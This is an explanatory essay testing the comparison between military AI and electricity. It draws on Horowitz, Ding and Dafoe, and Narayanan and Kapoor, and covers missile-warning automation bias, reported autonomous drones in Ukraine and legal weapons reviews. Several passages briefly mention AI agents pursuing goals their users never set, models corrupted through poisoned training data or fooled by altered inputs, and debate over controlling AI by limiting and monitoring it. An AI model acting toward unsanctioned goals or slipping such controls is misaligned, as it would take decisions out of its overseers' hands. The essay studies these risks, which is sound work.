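# Where the Electricity Analogy Breaks Down for Military AI

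## What the comparison between military AI and electricity claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks for which people need intelligence, such as recognizing a vehicle in a photograph or comparing plans of action. Armed forces are building it into intelligence analysis, logistics, command and weapons. Since about 2018, many strategists have explained AI's military importance by comparing it with electricity or the internal combustion engine. In this view, AI is an enabler, a technology that improves many military activities but is not itself a weapon. The comparison matters because people use it to decide how soon to expect change, where to spend money, and how much danger to expect from the technology itself.

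### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison began outside defense. In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kevin Kelly (2010), co-founder of the technology magazine *Wired*, imagined applying machine intelligence wherever people now apply electricity, and he expected this to be hundreds of times more disruptive than electrification. The version that caught on was his October 2014 article in *Wired*. He predicted that people would "cognitize" everything they had once electrified, and that the next ten thousand start-ups would each take an existing product and add AI. Within weeks, the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2014) asked whether AI is another tool, like electricity or the car, or something radically different because it embodies intelligence. He agreed with Kelly that it is a tool.

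Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, turned the comparison into the slogan "AI is the new electricity." Synced's *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017) dates his Stanford talk to January 25 of that year. As Lynch (2017) reported it, Ng could hardly think of an industry that AI would not transform within several years. He also likened worry about killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and said that the real problem was lost jobs. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) counted about 37,000 Google hits for the slogan in January 2020.

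The political scientist Michael Horowitz applied the comparison to war. He wrote that "Artificial intelligence is not a weapon" in *The promise and peril of military applications of artificial intelligence*, a short article from April 2018 presented by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He made the full argument a month later in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), where he sorts technologies by their basic use. A missile inflicts damage, a telegraph connects people, a railroad moves things, and electricity has no single purpose because it goes into all of them. He argues that AI belongs with electricity because much the same image recognition is used to tag vacation photos and to analyze drone video in Project Maven, a US military program. On this view, AI's effect on military power will depend on the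 particular applications that people build.

Horowitz limited this claim to narrow AI, meaning systems that do one constrained task, such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go. He set broader systems aside because experts disagreed on whether they were near or centuries off. His 2018 claim therefore doesn't cover a system that can take on many kinds of task and choose its own steps. People who repeat the comparison today often leave out that limit.

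### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists call technologies like electricity general-purpose technologies. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe, of the AI company DeepMind, criticized strategists for likening AI to electricity without examining the comparison. In *Engines of power* (2023), they studied how electricity had affected armies and navies. Following the economists, they define a general-purpose technology by three characteristics.

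In this comparison, military AI would keep improving as electrical technology did. In the 1880s a first-class British warship carried three dynamos, each supplying 16 kilowatts (200 amps at 80 volts). After the Second World War the navy moved to generators of 1,000 kilowatts, each about sixty times as powerful as one of those dynamos. By 1960 electrical equipment made up 30 percent of the cost of a British warship.

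A pervasive technology has many users and many kinds of use. Screws have little variety of use, because the many industries that use them always do so to fasten something. Electricity had both many users and many uses, and militaries used it for harbor searchlights, firing guns and field telephones.

The last mark is complementarity, meaning that the technology delivers its full benefit only when other technologies change with it. A factory owner who replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor saved little. The gain came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the plant. At sea, heavy guns became effective at long range once electric range finders and communications let a central station direct them together. That system of fire control was the main advance in the dreadnought, the battleship that made its predecessors obsolete.

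Ding and Dafoe use these criteria to exclude other famous inventions from the general-purpose technologies. Aircraft engines improved steadily and depended on other advances, but they have few uses. Submarines also had few uses, and less room to improve. Ding and Dafoe concede in the 2021 draft that the boundary is unclear, and some scholars count aircraft as general-purpose.

### The conclusions people draw

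Ding and Dafoe conclude from the history of electricity that general-purpose technologies like it have broad but slow military effects. American factories did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. The British navy introduced electric gun firing in the early 1870s, yet by 1914 only half of its battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central director. The US Army's electrically powered minigun reached the battlefield in Vietnam. If AI follows the same timetable, counting from the early 2010s breakthroughs in deep learning (the method behind most current AI), the wait for broad military effects could last until around the 2050s. That date is the weakest part of the argument because it applies electricity's timetable to AI, and Ding and Dafoe themselves cite evidence that the wait for a productivity boost has shortened from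 one general-purpose technology to the next.

The comparison also implies that no single "AI weapon" will decide a war. Late nineteenth-century writers expected electricity to produce such a weapon. An 1889 publication predicted engines that would deliver shocks on the battlefield, another in 1896 predicted destructive rays, and in 1911 a magazine predicted that guns would be as obsolete as the bow and arrow by 1950. None of this happened. Electricity changed war through signaling, lighting, fire control and, less visibly, factory production: American industry built more than 250,000 planes in the Second World War. Ding and Dafoe therefore expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support than in autonomous weapons.

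If military AI is like electricity, "arms race" is a misleading phrase. Ding and Dafoe cite it as a typical case of treating AI as a narrow technology like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. Rivals in an arms race build up stocks of a known weapon and compare them, and it is hard to say what the equivalent stock of electricity would have been. Horowitz suggests late nineteenth-century competition in steel and chemicals as a closer parallel.

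The best-supported conclusion is that military use of electricity depended on a strong civilian electrical industry. Imperial Russia had electrical inventions. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, Japan sent a delegation to learn from its mine school in 1877, and its forces pioneered radio jamming in 1904. But it had no leading electrical companies and imported critical components such as high-voltage transformers. When 100,000 of its soldiers were captured at Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies there had only 25 telephones. By then Britain, which had a strong civilian electrical industry, had equipped its fleet with radio and electric fire control.

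Ding and Dafoe use submarines, which needed a much narrower pool of skills, to check whether poverty or officers' hostility to new machines could explain Russia's trouble with electrification. Russia did far better with submarines. It entered the war with 18 diesel-electric boats, and its Bars class sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, compared with 15 sunk by British submarines in that sea. The check is useful, but it still rests on two countries, and Russian submarines also had an electrical weakness because they depended on German diesel-electric engines. The lesson for AI would be that a wide base of engineers matters more to a military than a few star researchers or one brilliant system.

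Horowitz started from the same comparison and thought it possible that commercial AI would spread quickly and narrow the gaps between militaries. Ding and Dafoe reject that. Settling such a dispute requires understanding why electrification went as it did, since the likeness between AI and electricity is not enough.

Ding and Dafoe describe their study as a single case and say that AI differs from electricity in many relevant ways, such as the autonomy they call distinctive of some AI systems. They add that the lessons apply only to the extent that AI's technical properties are comparable to electricity's and today's military competition and international system resemble those of the late nineteenth century. They do not work out which of their conclusions autonomy would affect. Ding has since turned to part of that question in a new project on how AI will shape military accidents, mentioned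 in *EJIS conversations*, an interview series of the British International Studies Association.

### How people train AI, and what they let it do

Most current AI systems are models that learn from examples. A model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. To build a model that spots trucks in aerial photographs, engineers give it a photograph that someone has labeled, compare its answer with the label, and use a procedure that adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Coursera's *AI is the New Electricity for Business & Society*, a report on a later talk by Ng, describes the result as software that takes an input A and quickly produces a simple response B. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. Developers then train them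 further by rewarding the answers or actions they want.

Nobody writes down a rule for what a truck looks like. Any rule the model has is spread across its numbers. Anyone who tampers with the examples it learns from can therefore change the model, and nobody can read its behavior off the numbers as a programmer reads ordinary code. This inability to derive or explain a learned system's behavior from its parts is called opacity. Older AI, such as the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on rules that people wrote and could inspect.

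NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University, complained that the single word "AI" obscures differences in what people let such models do. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system recommends targets or courses of action to a person, who formally decides. An autonomous weapon can have the same hardware as one that a person controls. In Horowitz's example, a pilot at another location flies the MQ-9 Reaper drone and decides when it fires; an autonomous Reaper would look the same from outside and differ only in its software. The same target-recognition model could be used in an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system, and the two differ little in practice if the person in charge approves every recommendation without checking.

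An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal it has been given. Usually a language model proposes an action, other software executes it, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next one. For example, a supply officer might tell an agent to find out why spare parts are late, and it could search the databases, write to the depot and place a new order. That agent is not a weapon, and an autonomous weapon is not necessarily an agent in this broad sense, because it may do only one narrow thing.

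### When a difference counts

AI differs from electricity, but a difference defeats a conclusion drawn from the analogy only if the conclusion depends on the feature that differs. Testing such a conclusion means identifying what made it true of electricity and checking whether AI has that property too.

The opacity of AI models does not weaken the conclusion that military AI has broad effects. Electricity had broad effects because it was a useful input to signaling, lighting, gunnery and manufacturing. A model that sorts drone video or forecasts demand for spare parts can be just as useful whether or not anyone can explain how it reaches its answers.

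The comparison often comes with the unargued conclusion that AI is no more hazardous than other enablers, and Ng's remark about Mars comes close to saying this. Electricity has killed many people, but engineers learned to make it manageable. They can calculate what load a circuit will bear, put a fuse at the weak point, and expect a motor that passed its tests to run the same way next week under the same load. They cannot do the equivalent calculation for an opaque model, and a test covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. The analogy therefore doesn't support the conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. AI might prove safe enough because militaries confine it to modest jobs, test it patiently, or keep the means to stop it, but evidence for that would have to come from AI itself rather than from electricity's safety record.

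Opacity can even support one of the other conclusions. Horowitz notes that commanders' trust in a technology depends partly on whether it works in predictable and explainable ways. If so, opacity is a reason to expect slow adoption, unless a military under pressure fields systems it does not understand.

The test depends on correctly explaining why a pattern held for electricity. Ding and Dafoe attribute the long delay to the need for complementary inventions, new skills and reorganization. Someone who thinks AI can supply some of those skills could accept their history and still doubt the 2050s timeline.

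Four features of AI may have no parallel in electricity. People can delegate judgment to it, not only physical work. An enemy can deceive it with altered inputs or corrupt it through the data it learns from. Its learned behavior is opaque. It may also act as an agent, perhaps toward goals its user never set. People who weigh these features take roughly four positions: AI is still an enabler, it is closer to a weapon, it is an enabler with a higher accident risk than electricity or engines carried, or it is a category of its own.

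## The view that AI is still an enabler, like electricity

Michael Horowitz has compared AI to electricity since 2018, and still did after two years as a senior Pentagon official for emerging technology. In 2025 Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter *ChinaTalk*, asked him what test result would convince him that AI was the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon. Horowitz replied that this was the wrong way to think about AI because it is "a general purpose technology, not a specific widget." He expects AI to change national power as electricity and engines did, directly through new military uses and indirectly by making economies richer. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, September 2025), he and the researcher Lauren Kahn argue that the United States is chasing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed human thinking, and neglecting to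 put existing AI to use.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a civilian version of this view. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicted that AI would take decades to transform economies and societies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) later clarified that "normal" means people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that AI is trivial or predictable. A more capable model removes only one of several delays, because developers must still turn its capabilities into products, users must learn to work with them, and institutions must change their rules and structures. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

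People who hold this view can accept that AI has all four features that seem to set it apart from electricity. They claim that older machines had these features to a lesser degree, that danger comes from particular uses of AI, and that militaries are cautious and learn from experience.

### Older machines with the same features

Horowitz's examples include older counterparts for most of the four features, though he does not address the features individually. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he places machines on a scale by how much latitude they have. A toaster responds mechanically, an automated system follows programmed steps, and an autonomous system has some freedom, within constraints, in how it reaches a goal. Mines and homing torpedoes already strike without a person choosing each target.

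Nuclear forces are a more alarming precedent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) points out that states have automated parts of them since the 1960s. By most accounts, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system would respond to signs of a nuclear attack by trying to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it, but it did not use AI.

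Enemies have long fooled sensors with jamming and decoys. Machines also misled their users in unforeseen ways before machine learning. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided the system was wrong and reported a malfunction.

Agency is the feature of AI that is hardest to match in earlier technologies. An autopilot holds a course that someone set, but it does not work out that the mission requires a different one. Electricity has no similar ability, and the closest precedent is a human subordinate.

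These precedents show that militaries have faced similar problems before, but not that the old remedies will work. Horowitz himself concedes that algorithms differ from military computer networks in how they can fail. The networks have well-known security holes, but a network can work well until someone hacks it. An algorithm can be hacked too, but it can also fail because its training data were inadequate or because someone used it for the wrong job.

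### Why the use matters more than the technology

Horowitz argues that the danger lies in the job people give the machine, and he contrasts a calculator with an algorithm that detects missile launches. A calculator that makes diners overconfident when they split a restaurant bill does little harm, but an algorithm that makes a watch officer overconfident could do enormous harm. When a logistics planner misjudges the demand for truck tires, some trucks wait while a clerk places another order. When a missile-warning filter makes an error, officials may have only minutes to notice it.

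In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review podcast, Horowitz also says that people too rarely ask what did the job before AI, and how well. An error-prone algorithm may still be an improvement if the exhausted person it assists made more errors without it.

In the conversation with Schneider, Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, described attack drones in Ukraine that pilots steer by video. Elite pilots hit their targets up to 70 or 75 percent of the time, while average ones managed 15 to 20 percent, partly because jamming cuts the signal. With software that guides the drone over the last few hundred meters, Joshi said, the rate exceeds 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training. His figures come from talking to operators and from what he has seen of the companies building the software, so they are rougher than results from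 a controlled trial. They still show why someone who compares AI-guided drones with earlier ones might see AI as an ordinary improvement to an existing weapon.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that, in civilian life, AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so institutions have many chances to intervene between an invention and its effects. They also warn against judging risk by how many people in a high-stakes profession use AI. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an earlier essay, "AI safety is not a model property," among their foundational work.

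Electricity fits this part of the case well, because its danger depends on how it is used, as a flashlight and an electric fence show. So AI's similarity to electricity cannot show that any particular military use of AI is safe.

### Are militaries cautious enough?

Horowitz thinks many predictions of disaster assume that armed forces will behave foolishly. Militaries want systems that work, and systems with serious safety flaws don't. In the United States, difficulty validating AI for critical systems has been a key obstacle to adoption. Leaders also want to control escalation, which gives them a reason not to hand nuclear decisions to software. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all said that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. On the podcast, he went further and proposed presuming that fielded systems basically work, because militaries would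 not field them otherwise.

His argument depends heavily on that presumption, and there is evidence against it. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, found that the US Department of Defense lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. If so, officials may want systems that work and still be unable to tell which ones do.

Military incentives may also differ from civilian ones. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor exempt military AI from their argument because of its "unique dynamics." His *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) describes the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, in which leaders told the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Exercises that use too little AI face a funding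 review. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, also wants rapid adoption and says the department has historically used too little AI.

Michael's complaint that AI was used too little supports Horowitz's account of the past, since a reckless institution would have used more. Horowitz also says the Pentagon has been slow to expand uses of AI that have proved effective. He foresaw that governments might push reluctant militaries to move faster, and the 2026 orders fit that possibility. They weaken the argument that military caution will lead to safe use, because the cautious people may not get to decide. But the orders alone do not show that testers have approved bad systems, and US policy still requires a person in the loop for nuclear decisions.

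Sullivan's second objection is that mistakes are harder to detect in war than in civilian work. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but after an airstrike nobody may find out who was in the building, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking. He cites military researchers who attributed about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Those were largely human errors, so they don't count against AI in particular, but a military that cannot reliably find its own mistakes will also have trouble learning how often its software makes them.

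### The life cycle of trust in a new technology

Researchers disagree about whether AI will undermine strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power feels pressure to strike first in a crisis. Most who write about it think it will. There is little evidence either way, because states have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. Horowitz proposes that both sides could be right at different times. In his model, the danger depends on the difference between how effective people believe a system is and how effective it is.

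A new technology often starts with a period of hype, when people think it works better than it does. Hype does little harm if the technology disappoints people before anyone fields it. It becomes dangerous when it gets a flawed system into service, because users then show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz's example is an algorithm that is right 80 percent of the time but that people treat as right 95 percent of the time, so in a hundred judgments they expect five errors and get twenty. An algorithm no better than a coin flip poses less of this risk, since its users soon notice. One that is right 90 percent of the time is harder to doubt, so an improvement in accuracy can make careless reliance more likely.

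Disappointment or an accident can then produce a trust gap, in which people's expectations fall while the technology keeps improving, until it works better than they believe. The harm comes from not using something that would have helped. Early in the American Civil War, breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew, which probably hurt the army's performance. In a more recent survey, soldiers who call in air support preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones with identical capabilities.

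With enough knowledge and experience, users reach calibration, meaning their expectations match what the system does. Training can help them reach it sooner. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to overtrust it, while those who knew more judged it more accurately.

Horowitz calls his curve notional, and it does not fit every technology. DVD players and MP3 players spread steadily without much hype. Early accidents may also turn an institution against a technology, which he thinks helped cause past collapses in AI funding. The model gives no dates and no way to measure perceived effectiveness, so a commander cannot use it to tell whether her unit trusts a system too much. It is most useful as a warning that risk does not fall steadily as technology improves.

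### How the life cycle would work for missile warning

Suppose a state trains an algorithm to detect missile launches in sensor data. No large record of nuclear attacks exists, so engineers have to train it on simulated ones, and it may misread anything the simulation left out. An enemy might also hack it or feed it false signals.

Suppose too that it examines 10,000 harmless events a year and mistakes one in a thousand of them for a launch. It would be 99.9 percent accurate on those events but would still raise ten false alarms a year. In a year without an attack, every alarm would be false. An officer who took 99.9 percent as the chance that an alarm was real would be badly wrong.

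During the hype period, the state might cut the number of watch officers because the algorithm seems so good. Then there would be no one like Petrov to stop a false alarm. If it kept the officers, they might defer to the screen and report a false alarm as an attack.

Suppose engineers improve an algorithm after an embarrassing false alarm, but commanders no longer trust it. An older sensor reports an attack, and the algorithm correctly identifies the report as false. The commanders ignore the algorithm and lose minutes they could have used to find the mistake.

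Once officers' trust in the algorithm matches its reliability, they know the conditions in which it errs and treat an alarm as a reason to check other sensors. The algorithm may then lower the risk of war, since it can detect a launch sooner and give leaders longer to think. Horowitz allows that a little remaining distrust might even be useful as a guard against automation bias.

Calibration is harder for this job than for most because officers can learn from quiet years how often the algorithm raises false alarms, but not whether it would catch a real attack. Horowitz answered on the Texas National Security Review podcast that human watch officers also learn from simulated attacks, and that a missile launch is a fairly distinct event to recognize. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the algorithm with a perfect human, but it is less convincing for events that the simulations omitted.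 Petrov could draw on what he knew beyond the display, which an algorithm trained only on sensor data cannot do.

### Why Horowitz ties the risk to second-strike forces

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in this capability, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A state whose submarines will survive any attack can wait and check an alarm, while one that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first minutes has reason to act fast. The fearful state may adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, or authorize lower commanders in advance to launch. Even unreliable software appeals to such a state if it saves time.

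On this account, the same warning algorithm would be more dangerous in North Korea than in the United States, and Horowitz says he worries more about North Korea. He suggests that Pakistan might also be tempted to automate. Russia partly fits the pattern, since it considers itself weaker than the United States in conventional forces and has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. Horowitz adds that autocrats may also like automation because it lets them depend on fewer people who might disobey.

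If the argument is right, much of the danger comes from a state's circumstances, which AI did not create, and this supports the enabler view. The Soviet Union built Perimeter with older technology because it feared losing its ability to retaliate. But AI might also change those circumstances. Drones and sensor networks could make mobile missile launchers and submarines easier to track, and fast conventional attacks could threaten a country's leaders. Horowitz doubts that tracking will soon improve enough to put these forces at risk, because launchers move before a strike arrives and monitoring submarines would take a huge number of sensors.

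He is more worried that only the United States may have a truly secure second strike. Russia and China have feared an American first strike for decades. If most nuclear powers doubt that their forces would survive one, his theory implies that most of them have a motive for risky automation, and it is reassuring about only a few countries.

### Does the argument hold for the AI agents of 2026?

Horowitz limits his 2026 article to algorithms that complete a specific task. He excludes AGI, which he defines as AI that can follow "broad, nonspecific instructions" and design its own subsidiary algorithms to solve new problems. He similarly confined his claims to narrow AI in 2018.

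Some AI that militaries now use is hard to place on either side of that boundary. An AI agent can take a broad instruction and write its own programs to carry it out. Few people would call it AGI for that alone, but it meets much of his definition. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sullivan adds that US forces reportedly used Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, when they began operations in Iran in February 2026. An analysis from Fudan University describes a wider shift in American military AI, from separate projects such as image recognition toward general frontier models on classified networks. Smaller states can follow by licensing such models instead of building their own, according to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center.

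Horowitz could reply that agents are in their hype period, which is when his model predicts the most danger. Militaries still field an agent for some purpose, and they can ask what it will do, who did that job before and what it has permission to access. He already distinguishes between uses in this way, and worries much less about an autonomous aircraft flying a mission that people assigned to it than about a theater commander letting an algorithm choose the targets and weapons for a large war. He also does not expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, and he points out that a breakthrough in a laboratory is not the same as adoption by a government.

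Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control an AI system without first making its goals match theirs, by limiting what it can do and watching what it does. They say this does not seem particularly hard. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes that control alone is enough for advanced systems. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) summarizes Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to test the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. An agent that usually succeeds may still fail unpredictably when someone repeats the task, and a single accuracy score would not show this.

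The reply works for an agent with a fixed job and few permissions. It weakens as the job gets broader, because the agent then chooses steps that nobody listed when approving its use. Calibration also gets harder, because an officer who has learned how often an agent errs in summarizing reports has learned little about how often it errs in planning a raid. A new version from the supplier may make even the error rate for summaries out of date. So the case for treating AI as an enabler is good for the task algorithms Horowitz set out to discuss, but it extends to agents only as far as militaries keep them to defined tasks.

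### What evidence would count against this view

Slow adoption would not show that AI is an enabler like electricity. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology's effects can arrive gradually at first even if the technology is not continuous with earlier ones. Better evidence is how AI fails and whether armed forces correct the failures.

If the danger of military AI lies in how it is used, serious accidents should cluster in high-stakes uses. Repeated serious harm from modest uses would count against the claim, especially if the older systems they replaced had not caused it. On the Texas National Security Review podcast, Horowitz described a version of this as a way he might be wrong. Militaries could add AI in many small places, each pretty good but imperfect, and the interactions could create a risk that nobody can easily measure or even describe.

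The claim about learning would fail if experienced users kept overtrusting their systems, or if militaries kept fielding AI that they could not test. Kuntz's finding and the Pentagon's instruction to put speed first are already some evidence of this, though neither is a record of accidents. The claim about second-strike forces would be weakened if a state with very secure forces handed nuclear decisions to AI while more vulnerable states did not. Horowitz doubts that governments would let anyone inspect their nuclear software, so outsiders may never find out.

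Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves. In August 2026 they published early evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, but it comes from only two case studies and could soon be out of date. Even if that changed, they would expect limits outside the technology, such as law and the pace at which organizations change, to slow AI's effects. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which they published in May 2026, urged governments to distribute defenses across society instead of relying on a single chokepoint to keep dangerous AI from spreading. A military that removes its own checks to move faster gives up some of the limits their argument depends on.

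## The view that AI is closer to a weapon

Horowitz wrote in 2018 that AI is not a weapon, and people who disagree with him may be making different claims. The functional claim is that some AI performs part of a weapon's function because it picks the target. The legal claim is that states must put some AI through the same checks as a new missile. The strategic claim is that advanced AI could upset the balance of power as nuclear weapons did. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

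### Software that chooses the target

On a warship around 1900, electricity could turn a gun turret and fire the gun, but a person chose the target. A drone with a camera and a small onboard computer can fly to an area, compare the camera's images with the kinds of object its model was trained to recognize, and dive at a match. Both weapons need electricity, but the drone's software also chooses the target.

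Mines already strike without a person choosing each target, and News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons use no AI. But a mine waits in one place for one kind of signal, while a drone with a trained model can search a wide area for trucks, fuel tanks or people. AI therefore extends this kind of autonomous strike to far more targets and places.

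Two reports from Ukraine in 2026 suggest that armed forces have begun to use such drones, though neither is fully confirmed. On June 10, *New Scientist* published an account from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center. According to a summary on the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometers to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their recognition software found. Operators had no video and no way to intervene. They later sent piloted drones to look and concluded that the attack had killed several soldiers and destroyed a truck.

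The test took place about two years before the report, and there is no video of the attack. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* adds that Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology and has a commercial interest in it, but did not oversee the test. Kyiv had not confirmed the test by August, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and Ukraine's defense ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* leaves out these caveats and states as fact that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024.

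The other report concerns a Russian drone that exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. In August *The New York Times* reported that Ukrainian officials and forensic experts believed it was fully autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their evidence. The drone had no antenna to receive an operator's signal, and the half-dozen drones in its group sent no radio signals. It carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its unencrypted memory held terrain images for navigation, as well as code that the experts said showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

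The missing antenna suggests that nobody could steer the drone at the end of its flight, but it does not show who chose the target, since someone could have programmed an exact point before launch. The code is relevant to that question, but the account of it comes from Ukrainian investigators, who are on one side of the war. The *Times* reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and their article does not show the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the reporters' photographs were its own, which supports only the claim about the hardware.

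If the investigators are right, operators and software both helped choose the target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators sent the drone to a particular gas station, where software trained to recognize propane tanks picked a target. The drone then failed to avoid a nearby building and exploded close to people sheltering below. A pilot with a video link might have steered clear or called off the attack. That is a reason to worry about removing the pilot, but these deaths do not show that the software mistook a civilian for a soldier.

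Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, told the *Times* that Ukraine had tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. His admission may be better evidence that armies are trying such weapons. The test seems to conflict with the ministry's ban, unless the ban allowed testing.

Delegated judgment is the only one of AI's four unusual features that clearly supports the functional claim. Vulnerability to deception does not distinguish autonomous weapons from other software. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, much as a pilot releases flares to confuse a heat-seeking missile, but spammers use similar tricks on email filters.

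AI's opacity makes it less like an ordinary weapon. In the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross contrasts autonomous weapons, which can be unpredictable, with a bullet, whose path is predictable. AI's agency also weakens the comparison, because the closest precedent for it is a subordinate rather than a munition.

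### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a specific military target. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons as a matter of policy.

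An armed drone that picks its own targets clearly falls under this duty. Because of its software, a reviewer would need to ask questions that don't apply to an artillery shell, such as how often the drone mistakes a bus for a fuel truck, and in what light and terrain. The answers are less dependable because it is hard to see how the software reaches its decisions.

A weapon can also change after its review. Small Wars Journal notes that a software update could greatly expand what a weapon can do within a week, while militaries are used to equipment that stays much the same throughout its service life. Under the ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews, states should review a weapon again after they modify it, which is manageable for occasional updates. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a harder case, a system that keeps learning from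 battlefield data after its release. The approval would then cover an earlier version of the weapon, and an enemy could feed the system misleading data. Most AI systems do not learn this way, so the problem is still mostly in the future.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets, such as the systems that Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza and American forces in Iran. On a narrow reading, this software is a source of information, like a map or a radar screen. It does not injure anyone itself, and the person who orders the attack already has a legal duty to verify the target. If everything that informs an attack counted as a means of warfare, weather forecasts would need review too.

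The broader reading relies on the words "means or method," which suggest that the duty covers more than weapons. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argues that states should also review technology that is not a weapon if it is integral to military decisions and has a critical effect on a force's ability to attack.

Suppose software recommends 100 buildings a day as targets, and ten of them are mistakes. If officers catch half the mistakes, their forces will strike five wrong buildings every day. A review of the bombs would find nothing wrong, since each bomb would land where someone aimed it. The fault would lie in the software and in how much time officers had to check its recommendations.

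This makes the broader reading more persuasive for software whose recommendations commanders act on quickly and in large numbers than for software that sorts video for an analyst to study later. A state can also require a review without deciding whether the software is a weapon. In 2011 the US Air Force ordered legal reviews of "cyber capabilities" as well as weapons, but it exempted software meant only to gain access to an enemy's computers and collect data. The Air Force could draw a similar line for targeting software.

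A general-purpose AI agent fits Article 36 badly because it has no fixed use for a reviewer to assess. The same agent might order spare parts and propose targets on the same day. A state could review the agent's use for targeting, including its access to weapons and data, but only if it noticed that someone had given the agent that job. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders would rarely learn whether a review had taken place.

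### How states classify autonomous weapons now

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At its Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, the member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

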